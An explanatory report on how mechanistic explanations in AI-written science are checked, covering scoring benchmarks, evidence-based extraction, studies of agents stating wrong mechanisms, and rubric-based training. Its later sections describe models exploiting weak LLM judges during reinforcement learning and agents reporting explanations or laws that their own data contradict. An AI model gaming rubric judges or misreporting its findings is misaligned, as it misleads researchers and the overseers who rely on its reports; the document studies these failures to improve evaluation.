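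According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers have generally avoided spelling out what is necessary and sufficient for something to be a mechanism. That leaves no standard list of conditions for a program to test, so anyone who builds a check has to decide how much explanation to require.

### One claim at five levels

Here is the claim that rock salt melts ice, with more explanation at each level:

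| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Causal word only | The ice melts because of the salt. |
| Filled "mechanism" field | Mechanism: de-icing action |
| Named steps | Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and splits into ions. Water molecules keep leaving the ice for the film. The ions dilute the film, so fewer molecules return, and the ice shrinks. |
| Steps tied to evidence | The same steps, with a source for each |
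| Steps with a testable prediction | The same steps and sources, then: "Sugar also dilutes water, so it should lower the freezing point too." |

The prediction is correct, but a wrong mechanism can also have everything listed in the table. For example, a writer could change the rock-salt paragraph's explanation to "Salt dissolves in the film of water, dissolving releases heat, and the heat melts the ice." The writer could then cite a real paper about calcium chloride for the step about heat, and predict that stirring rock salt into a glass of water will warm it. The prediction is useful because anyone with a good thermometer can test it and find that the water cools slightly.

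The next table compares three simple checks on these texts. The keyword search looks for "because" or "mechanism", the schema requires a non-empty "mechanism" field, and the LLM classifier's instructions describe the five levels.

| Level | Keyword search | Schema check | LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal word only | Pass | Fail | Can see that there are no steps |
| Filled "mechanism" field | Pass | Pass | Can see that the field holds only a label |
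| Named steps | Fail | Pass, if the text is in the field | Can identify the steps |
| Steps tied to evidence | Fail | Pass, if the text is in the field | Can see the citations, but needs the sources to judge support |
| Steps with a testable prediction | Fail | Pass, if the text is in the field | Can identify the prediction and judge whether it follows |

The keyword search passes the two emptiest texts and fails the three fullest because they contain neither search word. If the search also included "so", it would pass the fuller texts too, but it still wouldn't distinguish them from the empty ones.

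A stricter schema could require a list of steps, an evidence identifier for each step, and a separate prediction. The levels could then be distinguished by which fields are filled in, but "salt acts on ice" would still count as a step, even though it doesn't explain how the salt acts.

The classifier's column shows the verdicts a capable model should be able to reach, and real verdicts will be less consistent. What a classifier looks for also depends on its instructions. *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026) uses machine learning to find mechanistic reasoning in students' speech. The field's established coding scheme has seven levels of such reasoning and, by design, doesn't assess whether the students' claims are accurate or their explanations complete. That suits research on how students think. Mechanistic reasoning can also be a sign of good work,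 since engineering students who reasoned more mechanistically about their prototypes tended to make changes that improved them. A classifier that applied the same scheme to generated documents would give the heat explanation credit for its steps.

### Scoring technical detail

*Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,645 materials science problems, mainly about batteries, taken from published papers. For each problem, an AI system proposes a solution, explains the mechanism and records its reasoning. A program then scores the response from 0 to 1 on each of six measures: coherence of reasoning, fit to the problem, mechanistic specificity, novelty, plausibility and how well the problem is broken down. Mechanistic specificity makes up 18% of the composite score.

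The specificity score has four parts:

1. **Vocabulary.** The program searches for 44 specific terms such as "lattice parameter", 23 more general ones such as "doping", and 13 vague ones such as "improve" and "novel".
2. **Quantities.** It looks for numbers with units, and five different kinds earn full marks.
3. **Laboratory techniques.** It looks for 23 methods, such as X-ray diffraction, and four earn full marks.
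4. **Length.** The explanation of the mechanism gets full marks if it is at least three times as long as the proposal.

The formula for vocabulary is

vocabulary = min(1, 3 × (3*h* + 1.5*m* + 0.5*v*) / 173),

where *h*, *m* and *v* are the numbers of specific, general and vague terms found, and 173 is the weighted total for all the terms on the lists. A text with four specific terms, two general ones and two vague ones scores 3 × (12 + 3 + 1) / 173, or 0.28. The vague words raise the score slightly, although Sourav and colleagues describe them as filler. The program doesn't interpret the sentences around the terms, so "the coating lowers porosity" and "the coating raises porosity" get the same vocabulary score.

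The separate score for fit to the problem includes a version of the causal-word check. This version searches for 13 patterns, such as "thereby" and "leading to", and gives full marks for that part of the score if it finds four of them.

Sourav and colleagues illustrate the scores with three proposals for improving a battery cathode that conducts poorly and loses capacity:

| Proposal | Coherence of reasoning | Mechanistic specificity | Composite |
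|---|---|---|---|
| From the published paper | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.608 |
| Fluent but vague | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.403 |
| Specific, but different from the paper's | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.612 |

The vague proposal, which recommends "optimizing composition and microstructure", has the most coherent reasoning, but its low specificity score shows that it is vague. (The benchmark's stated weights give it a composite of 0.458, not 0.403, but it still comes last.) Sourav and colleagues infer from the third proposal's high score that the benchmark rewards scientific quality rather than overlap with the published answer. That may be true here, but an equally detailed proposal that would fail in the laboratory could score just as well.

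Across the whole benchmark, proposals from published papers averaged 0.207 for specificity. A model specialised in chemistry averaged 0.171, and five systems without that specialisation averaged about 0.04. This suggests the score detects something real. However, the researchers set the target length to match the published papers, which gives those papers an advantage.

Two experts reviewed the format and its field definitions, but no expert rated the proposals to check whether the scores were right. Instead, two versions of Gemini compared pairs of proposals. One agreed with the composite score 60% of the time and the other 40%. They agreed with each other only 32% of the time, partly because one of them often declared a tie. GPT-5.5 found the mechanism coherent in 27 of 31 records taken from the papers, but that tests the benchmark's data, not its scoring.

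The team also tried to fool the program by stuffing proposals with jargon. This lowered their specificity scores by 0.13 on average, which is surprising because the score counts technical terms. The jargon probably included few terms from the lists. The lists are partly published, and a writer who knew them could get full marks for vocabulary by using 20 of the specific terms.

Sourav and colleagues describe their scores as proxies, not ground truth. The program processes all 2,645 proposals in less than 90 seconds. They estimate that an LLM judge would cost $150 to $400 per run.

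### Discarding mechanisms without evidence

A mechanism check can also require evidence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Mechanisms*, extracted 26,648 mechanisms from 13,689 papers on flexible sensors made of conductive fibres. Each mechanism follows all or part of the path

material → sensor → signal → system.

An invented example is silver-coated yarn → strain sensor → change in resistance → glove that tracks finger movements. The pipeline has five stages:

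1. A program splits each paper into blocks of text and records where each block came from.
2. A language model extracts short passages as evidence. The program keeps a passage only if its text matches the paper exactly, apart from minor differences in formatting.
3. Another model identifies materials, sensors, signals and systems in the accepted passages.
4. A third model assembles these into a path and links it to the evidence. It leaves out any part that the evidence doesn't support.
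5. Fixed rules remove duplicates and invalid links. If a mechanism has no valid evidence left, the program discards it.

As with the hardware properties, an exact match shows only that a passage is genuine. "We knitted the yarn into a glove" could pass without showing that stretching the yarn changes its resistance. The rule for discarding mechanisms is also lenient, since one valid passage is enough to keep a path with several steps.

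Chen and colleagues measured how much these weaknesses matter. With the full pipeline, 84% of mechanisms had support. Verification raised the share of complete paths that were accurate from 43% to 74%, but about a quarter still contained an error.

Even an accurate path may not be a mechanism in the sense of Machamer and colleagues. Their arrows stand for activities, but the path from yarn to glove omits what happens inside the yarn when someone bends a finger. Machamer and colleagues call a description with such gaps a *sketch*, and value it because it shows what remains to be discovered. Chen and colleagues' format has a similar benefit because it makes missing parts visible. It also records whether a paper's authors demonstrated a use or only proposed it. If they misunderstood their own sensor, the record will contain the same mistake.

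The collection helps language models answer questions about the sensor papers. Ten models answered 300 such questions, and a judge scored the answers without knowing which method had produced each one. Average correctness was 28.1% from memory, 55.6% with web search, 76.7% with the full text of the right paper and 82.5% with the extracted mechanisms and their evidence. On another 200 questions, half of them outside the collection's subject, the models averaged 55.6% with the mechanisms and 53.6% with web search. The experiment compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the mechanism format.

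### Checking for a particular mechanism

Jeong's OpenBioRQ, the set of unsolved biomedical questions whose citations an earlier section examined, uses a different checklist for each question. A language model writes five to eight criteria in advance, and every answer to that question faces the same list. The criteria state what an answer must mention, acknowledge, support with evidence or avoid. Each has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. An LLM judge reads the answer and the record of its searches, then gives each criterion a verdict *v* of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). The score is

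score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

and an answer with at least 0.5 counts as solving the question.

One question asks whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The criteria below are Jeong's, in shortened form, and the verdicts are for an invented answer:

| Type | Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Improving sleep as a way to increase clearance | 3 | 0 |
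| Mention | AQP4 polarisation as a key target | 2 | 1 |
| Acknowledge | No treatment aimed at this system has entered trials for Alzheimer's | 3 | 0.5 |
| Acknowledge | Better clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 | 0.5 |
| Support | Real preclinical evidence | 2 | 0 |
| Avoid | Claiming that these treatments work in humans | 3 | 1 |
| Avoid | Inventing trial results or citations | 2 | 1 |

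AQP4 is a protein that lets water through cell membranes, and polarisation means it is concentrated where brain cells touch blood vessels. The answer passes with a score of 10/18, or 0.56. If it didn't name AQP4 polarisation, it would score 8/18, or 0.44, and fail. An answer could recommend reducing the polarisation, which would probably make clearance worse, and still name it as a target. A strict judge might reject that answer, but the criterion doesn't require the judge to do so.

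Jeong's rule for writing criteria favours this kind of precision. It allows "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" but not "Discusses the mechanism well." The vaguer criterion is closer to what a reader wants to know, but judges are more likely to disagree about what it means.

Models can often name what a checklist requires without providing evidence for it. On 656 of the hardest questions, the GLM-5.1 model without search tools scored 40.2% on "mention" criteria and 19.3% on criteria that required evidence. With tools, it scored lower on both (32.5% and 17.1%).

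The checklists improved agreement between LLM judges. When the judges scored answers on a few general qualities, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.35, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order. With the checklists it was 0.82, probably because the judges no longer had to decide for themselves what a good answer should contain.

This improves reliability but is not evidence of validity. Suppose a checklist on road salt included the criterion "States that rock salt gives off heat as it dissolves". Two judges could agree perfectly about which answers met it, and both would reward a false claim. Agreement would also stay high if the checklist left out the most important step. Jeong has not yet compared the scores with those of human experts.

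### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

Human readers can also mistake technical detail for an explanation. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to +3. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones merely restated it. Half of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience.

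*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item about the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The item has a good explanation, that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, and a bad one, that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The neuroscience version of each adds that brain scans link the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

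The 2008 experiments tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience led novices and students to rate the bad explanations higher. It did not have this effect on experts, who rated the good explanations lower when they contained it.

The neuroscience had also made the explanations longer, which could have accounted for the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of neuroscience and length in an experiment with 322 people. Neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and greater length independently raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. Both effects were much smaller than the difference between bad explanations (−0.13) and good ones (0.58). When another 255 people chose between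 a good and a bad explanation, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In a third experiment, simple references to the brain had as much effect as technical jargon.

Later results differ on the size of the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience mainly raised the ratings given by those with less expertise. But among 887 students who rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class, it lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the average for the bad one. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which did not support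 the related claim that pictures of the brain make a text more credible.

*People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that add a label for the phenomenon, even when the label explains nothing. A non-expert might therefore be satisfied with "de-icing action" as an explanation. Irrelevant technical terms could raise both an automated vocabulary score and a layperson's rating, so agreement between the two might not show that the automated score is valid.

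## When the stated mechanism is wrong

An AI agent can reach a correct result but explain it with a mechanism that its own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found seven examples in 28 runs of a simulated physics experiment. All seven would pass a check for a stated mechanism, and their results held up when Eulig recalculated them.

### The particle-detector task

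The experiment simulates a light detector buried in glacial ice. A fast charged particle passing through the ice gives off a faint flash called Cherenkov light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agent has to find out whether the arrival times can be used to tell muons from electrons. Each simulation covers 50 particles that pass 10 to 25 metres from the detector.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track shines directly at the detector. Photons from that stretch arrive first, in a burst of a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a sparse tail of other light follows. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good measure for telling them apart is

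early fraction = photons within 1 nanosecond of the first / all photons detected from that particle.

Another candidate is the standard deviation of the arrival times, which is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each. After reading the final reports, Eulig classed a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions:

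- The agent's method gave the claimed result when rerun on the agent's own data.
- The agent's explanation contradicted those data, or the agent made a general claim that the conditions it had tested didn't support.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude runs with a wrong mechanism | Gemini runs with a wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
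| B | Also a five-step procedure that included challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The early-fraction formula and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Both candidate measures and a partly false account of the physics | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The zero for Claude with prompt B is less reassuring than it looks, because four of the five agents gave no mechanism for their final choice, and under Eulig's rule a run without a mechanism can't have a wrong one. Those four gave up on timing and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier. The zero for Gemini with prompt A includes a run in which the agent wrongly claimed near-complete separation at 10 metres, where its method did little better than chance.

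### A useful measure with a false explanation

The three Claude agents that went wrong with prompt A all saw that early light matters, but they mistakenly defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of the time between a particle's first and last photons. The table compares this measure with the early fraction, which Eulig calculated from the same simulations.

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
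|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photons in the first 20–25% of the time range | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share of photons in the first 20–25% of the time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Share of photons in the first nanosecond | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share of photons in the first nanosecond | 17 m | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The agents' measure separates electrons from muons well at 10 metres. The agents said this was because an electron's compact shower concentrates its photons at the very start of the signal. But the share of light that arrives in the first nanosecond is about twice as large for muons as for electrons.

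The real cause is the number of photons. At 10 metres, the detector typically records 114 photons from an electron and 14 from a muon. The larger group is more likely to include a few very late photons, which stretch the electron's time range. Suppose a muon's photons arrive over 40 nanoseconds and an electron's over 200. The first quarter of that range then lasts 10 nanoseconds for the muon and 50 for the electron, so nearly all the electron's light counts as early, even if it had no sharp start. At 25 metres, the detector records about four photons from either particle, and the difference disappears.

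All three agents noticed that the separation faded with distance, and they limited their claims accordingly. Those limits were honest and correct about where the measure works, but they don't fix the explanation of why it works. That explanation was false even at 10 metres, where the measure worked best. In the same way, a correct temperature limit for rock salt wouldn't make the heat explanation right. An engineer who relied on the agents' explanation to build a classifier from first-nanosecond light would get the two particles the wrong way round.

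One of these three cases is debatable. Eulig quotes the agent as writing that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons". That is true by the agent's own measure at 10 metres, and false only if "early" means the leading edge.

### When the agents had the right measure

With prompt C, all five Claude agents calculated the early fraction correctly and found that a window of 0.5 to 1 nanosecond worked best. They also warned that the measure looked unreliable at 25 metres, where there were too few photons. They succeeded because the hardest part was already in the prompt, which gave the formula, explained why muons might have a sharp leading edge, suggested windows to try and told the agents to look for failures. The result shows that the task was possible and that the model could carry out a specified analysis, but not that it could have found the measure itself. None of the five agents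 with prompt A found it.

Stating the right mechanism did not guarantee the right choice either. Two Claude agents with prompt B correctly explained that secondary electrons along a muon's track produce late light. That explanation implies a narrow early window, but neither agent chose one.

Prompt D included a false statement, that electrons should have more early light, to test whether agents would reject it. All five Claude agents found that their data showed the reverse. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure, reasoning that a muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It had not checked this claim against its own results, which showed spreads at 10 metres of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

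### Testing the mechanism under new conditions

Eulig proposes a *regime-shift test*, which checks an explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it. One of the Gemini 2.5 Flash runs provides an example:

1. **Extract the mechanism.** The agent argued that an electron's shower spreads out its light, so electrons should have the larger spread of arrival times at every distance.
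2. **Derive a prediction with a direction.** At 20 metres, the spread should be larger for electrons than for muons.
3. **Get data for those conditions.** The agent had already simulated 20 metres. Otherwise, one more simulation would have been necessary.
4. **Compare.** The spread was 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons. The prediction failed, so a person should review the mechanism before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

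The prediction had held at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons), so a test at that distance alone would have supported the false rule.

The regime-shift test flags four of the seven cases. It misses the other three, the Claude agents with the stretched time window, because they had limited their claims to short distances and the tie at 25 metres didn't contradict those claims. To catch these, Eulig uses a companion check that recalculates the early fraction from the same data and finds that muons, not electrons, have more light at the leading edge. This check requires someone to know in advance which measure is right, so it suits replications and textbook physics but not new problems. The regime-shift test needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy source of new data.

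Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so the fact that they caught all seven cases is weaker evidence that they work. A mechanism can also pass every test and still be wrong. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for a pass.

False alarms could be common when data are scarce. The early fraction is the right measure, yet at 25 metres the expected order did not appear in 11 of 26 simulations with 50 particles per type. A regime-shift test based on one such simulation would often have flagged a correct explanation. Chance also played a part in one of the seven cases. A Gemini agent said that muons always have the larger spread, but its run at 25 metres showed the reverse. When Eulig combined many runs, muons did have the larger spread at that distance. The agent was still at fault for calling its measure robust despite its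 own contrary result.

The study shows that this kind of error happens but doesn't measure how often. It covers one simulation and three models that are no longer current, with five runs per prompt for Claude and one for each Gemini model. Even if the 20 Claude runs were a random sample of some larger set, 4 in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. Eulig alone classified the runs, which matters most for borderline cases such as the ambiguous "early fraction". Eulig has published the simulation data, so others can check the numbers behind each verdict.

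Some users may not need to check the mechanism. Eulig accepts that testing the result is enough when people will use a method only under the conditions they tested. A classifier that separates particles at 10 metres is useful at 10 metres, regardless of why it works. The mechanism matters when someone wants to apply the finding under other conditions, which is usually why a research document includes one.

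In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) test whether an agent's answer came from the data it analysed. They gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, then repeated them with the relevant evidence removed or reversed. Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were correct, responded to the removal of the evidence, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still chose it by eliminating the other options.

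A single run can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents could carry out the same analysis and give the same answer, even if only one of them would have answered differently with different data. An agent that sticks to a well-established fact when the data look odd isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But the experiment shows that its answer doesn't depend on the data, which is a problem if its report presents the answer as a finding from the data.

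### Several mechanisms can fit the same data

Sometimes no analysis of the existing data, however careful, can identify the right mechanism. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) argues that several incompatible mechanisms often fit the same observations. When they do, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation can show which one is true.

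McCormick's example comes from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones. The first generation was all round and yellow. When he crossed those hybrids with each other, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Two mechanisms predict that ratio:

- **Inheritance.** Each hybrid has one factor for round seeds and one for wrinkled, and passes on either with equal chance. Round is dominant, so only offspring with two wrinkled factors (1/4 of them) are wrinkled. Colour works the same way and independently, which makes 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the offspring round and yellow.
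- **Coin flips.** Parents don't matter. Every seed has a 3/4 chance of being round and, separately, a 3/4 chance of being yellow.

Counting more offspring of the hybrids could never separate these explanations, but a different cross can. In a *testcross*, the experimenter crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, which can pass on only wrinkled and green factors. The hybrid's contribution then decides how each seed looks, and its four possible contributions are equally likely. These are the expected numbers for 1,600 offspring:

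| Offspring | Hybrid × hybrid, both mechanisms | Testcross, inheritance | Testcross, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, yellow | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Round, green | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Wrinkled, yellow | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Wrinkled, green | 100 | 400 | 100 |

McCormick also proves a general limit. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same data but give different answers to some question, such as what a testcross will yield. Because the data are the same, a method that gives the first mechanism's answer with probability *p* does so whichever mechanism is true. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p* if the first is true and at least *p* if the second is. At least one of those probabilities is 1/2 or more, so the method does no better than a coin toss in the worse case. More data of the same kind can't change this.

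A fluent document can present one possible mechanism as established and hide the fact that others fit the same evidence. McCormick calls this *narrative collapse* and notes that people did it long before language models. In the 19th century, many doctors believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul-smelling places had more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health, but both facts also fit the theory that germs caused disease. Researchers told the two explanations apart with new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons of cholera among people with different water supplies. McCormick leaves open how often language models make the same mistake.

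McCormick argues that preferring the simplest mechanism that fits is also an assumption, and that a document should state it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a case in which this preference led to the wrong choice. Chauhan gave Claude agents data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws, such as air resistance that grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. One agent's own analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar proportional law because it was simpler. The wrong law still passed tests on later data and on new starting conditions.

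Across five worlds with altered air resistance, all five reported laws passed the prediction tests, but only one was right. With altered gravity, four of the five laws were right but only one passed, possibly because small errors grow over many orbits. These counts are preliminary because Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials. Still, they show that testing on unseen data is not enough to identify the right law if the competing laws make nearly the same predictions there. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which a model predicted planets' paths accurately but its force predictions implied a nonsensical law.

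A report could list the alternatives, and good models can generate many of them. In one test in *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), exactly 160 diagrams of cause and effect fitted the data. GPT-5 proposed only valid diagrams, but it kept repeating itself and found only 71.2% of the 160. A reader who checked each proposal against the data would find no errors and would not know that other diagrams were missing. *HypoSpace* also analyses data on six yeast genes, where one experiment that disabled two particular genes together ruled out far more explanations than the others did. Choosing the right experiment can therefore matter more than collecting many results.

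### What an explicit mechanism is good for

Even a wrong mechanism can be useful if it is explicit enough to test. For example, anyone with a thermometer can refute the claim that rock salt melts ice by heating it, but a label such as "de-icing action" gives them almost nothing to test.

In Eulig's results, the Gemini agent stated a general rule about electrons that a reviewer could test at 20 metres. The agents that relied on photon counts without explaining them offered no mechanism to refute. Their method has a weakness too, because the large difference in counts at 10 metres is gone by 25. A reviewer could still retest the result at other distances, but would have no explanation to suggest where the method might fail. A quality score that penalised wrong mechanisms but ignored missing ones would give the less informative reports higher marks.

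The philosopher William Wimsatt argues in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987) that a false model can reveal what it has left out. For example, biologists use models of evolution without natural selection as a baseline. If real populations differ from the model's predictions, the difference suggests where selection may be acting and how strongly. Even if they match, selection may still be acting in ways the model doesn't address.

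A false model's usefulness depends on how it is false. Wimsatt's list ranges from models that are accurate only in a narrow range, to models that omit an important cause, to models that are "totally wrong-headed" because many of the things they describe don't exist. He finds productive uses for most kinds, but a wrong-headed model is useful at best as a formula for fitting data. By this standard, several of the agents' errors are of the more useful kinds. The rule about electrons is accurate at 10 metres and fails only when extended. The explanation based on leading edges omits the number of photons, but a researcher who asked why the separation fades with distance could discover that photon number matters.

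This defence works only if someone carries out the test. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analyses more than 25,000 agent runs across eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that agents mainly look for ways a claim could fail, instead of building the most convincing case for it.

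McCormick recommends adding a short appendix, called a *mechanism card*, to every mechanistic explanation. The card lists the assumptions made about the mechanism and the measurements, the conclusions that follow from them, and the alternatives that remain possible. It must also name at least one observation that would rule the mechanism out. For the coin-flip account of Mendel's peas, that could be a testcross that produces equal numbers of all four kinds of seed. A program can check that the card names such an observation, but someone still has to do the experiment.

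## What happens when training rewards required content for being present

Passing a check for required content is weaker evidence that a document is sound once developers have trained the model to pass it. Training reinforces whatever scores highly, so a model may learn to include a mechanism without learning to get it right.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

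*Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which has four variants. In the table below, the basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* and the length example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The other two are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
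| Regressional | The measure is only an imperfect sign of the goal | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets the tallest players, not the best |
| Extremal | The measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Ten references are usually better than two, but a short report with 500 is probably padded |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, because something else causes both | Well-informed writers give longer answers, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better informed |
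| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | A model learns which phrases satisfy an LLM judge |

The damage depends on how large the measure's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law* treats a measure M as the goal G plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form, and pushing M higher at worst stops helping. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of G, the correlation turns negative among the top scorers, so a higher M tends to mean a lower G.

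### From a checklist to a reward

Developers can train models on mathematics or code by testing whether the answer is right. Open questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no such test, so developers often reward the model for satisfying a checklist, or *rubric*. The usual procedure is:

1. A person or a language model writes a checklist for each question and gives each item a weight.
2. The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16.
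3. An LLM judge marks each item as met (1) or not met (0) in each answer.
4. A program calculates each answer's reward.
5. The training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to more questions.

The usual reward is the weighted sum that Jeong used for grading finished answers, Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *w* are the weights and *v* the verdicts. In training, the score also affects what the model learns to write.

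Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about road salt. Answer A is "Rock salt stops working below about −21 °C." Answer B repeats this and adds a false sentence, "It melts ice by giving off heat as it dissolves."

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the temperature below which rock salt stops working | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how rock salt melts ice | 2 | 0 | 1 |
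| States how much salt to spread | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The false sentence raises the reward by a third of a point, so training would make answers like B more common.

Adding the item "Contains no false statements" would put answer A ahead only if the item had a weight above 2. With a weight of 1, answer A would score 4/7 (0.57) and answer B 5/7 (0.71), so the answer with the false sentence would still score higher. With a weight of 2, the answers would tie. A more specific item, "Explains that salt lowers the freezing point", would stop rewarding the false sentence, but it wouldn't penalise it or any other false statement in the answer.

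### When the judge credits missing content

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions, using checklists written by language models. In each field, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

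A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers without influencing the training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of items in each field.

To find out how much of the apparent progress was real, the team calculated an *exploitation rate* every 25 training steps:

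exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items

An item is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits ten items of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel rejected most of what the model was newly earning credit for. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when GPT-4o-mini judged their medical answers.

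The model trained with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 steps on HealthBench, a medical test that uses checklists written by physicians. Its score then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models classify all 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a new item and the whole panel rejected it. These are the three main types, with invented examples:

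| The judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of an item with several parts | 36.0% | The item asks for rock salt's temperature limit and a substitute for colder nights, but the answer gives only the limit |
| Credits something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The item asks why salt damages bridges, but the answer says only that it does |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The item asks how salt lowers the freezing point, but the answer says only that salt is useful on icy roads |

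The most common specific error was accepting a two-part item when only one part was met (32.9%), even though the judge's instructions required every part. The next most common was accepting a match on the broad topic alone (21.1%). In another 16.6% of cases, the main claim was there but a required reason, contrast or qualification was missing. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

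*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 took 1,000 answers from training and deleted everything that satisfied a particular item. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the items it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Credit was therefore only about 1.1 to 1.4 times as likely with the required content as without it. The test covered only items the judge had already credited, so it may overrepresent items that the judge accepts too easily.

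Three strong judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in its instructions, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each answer with and without the checklist:

gap = average log-probability per token without the checklist − average with it

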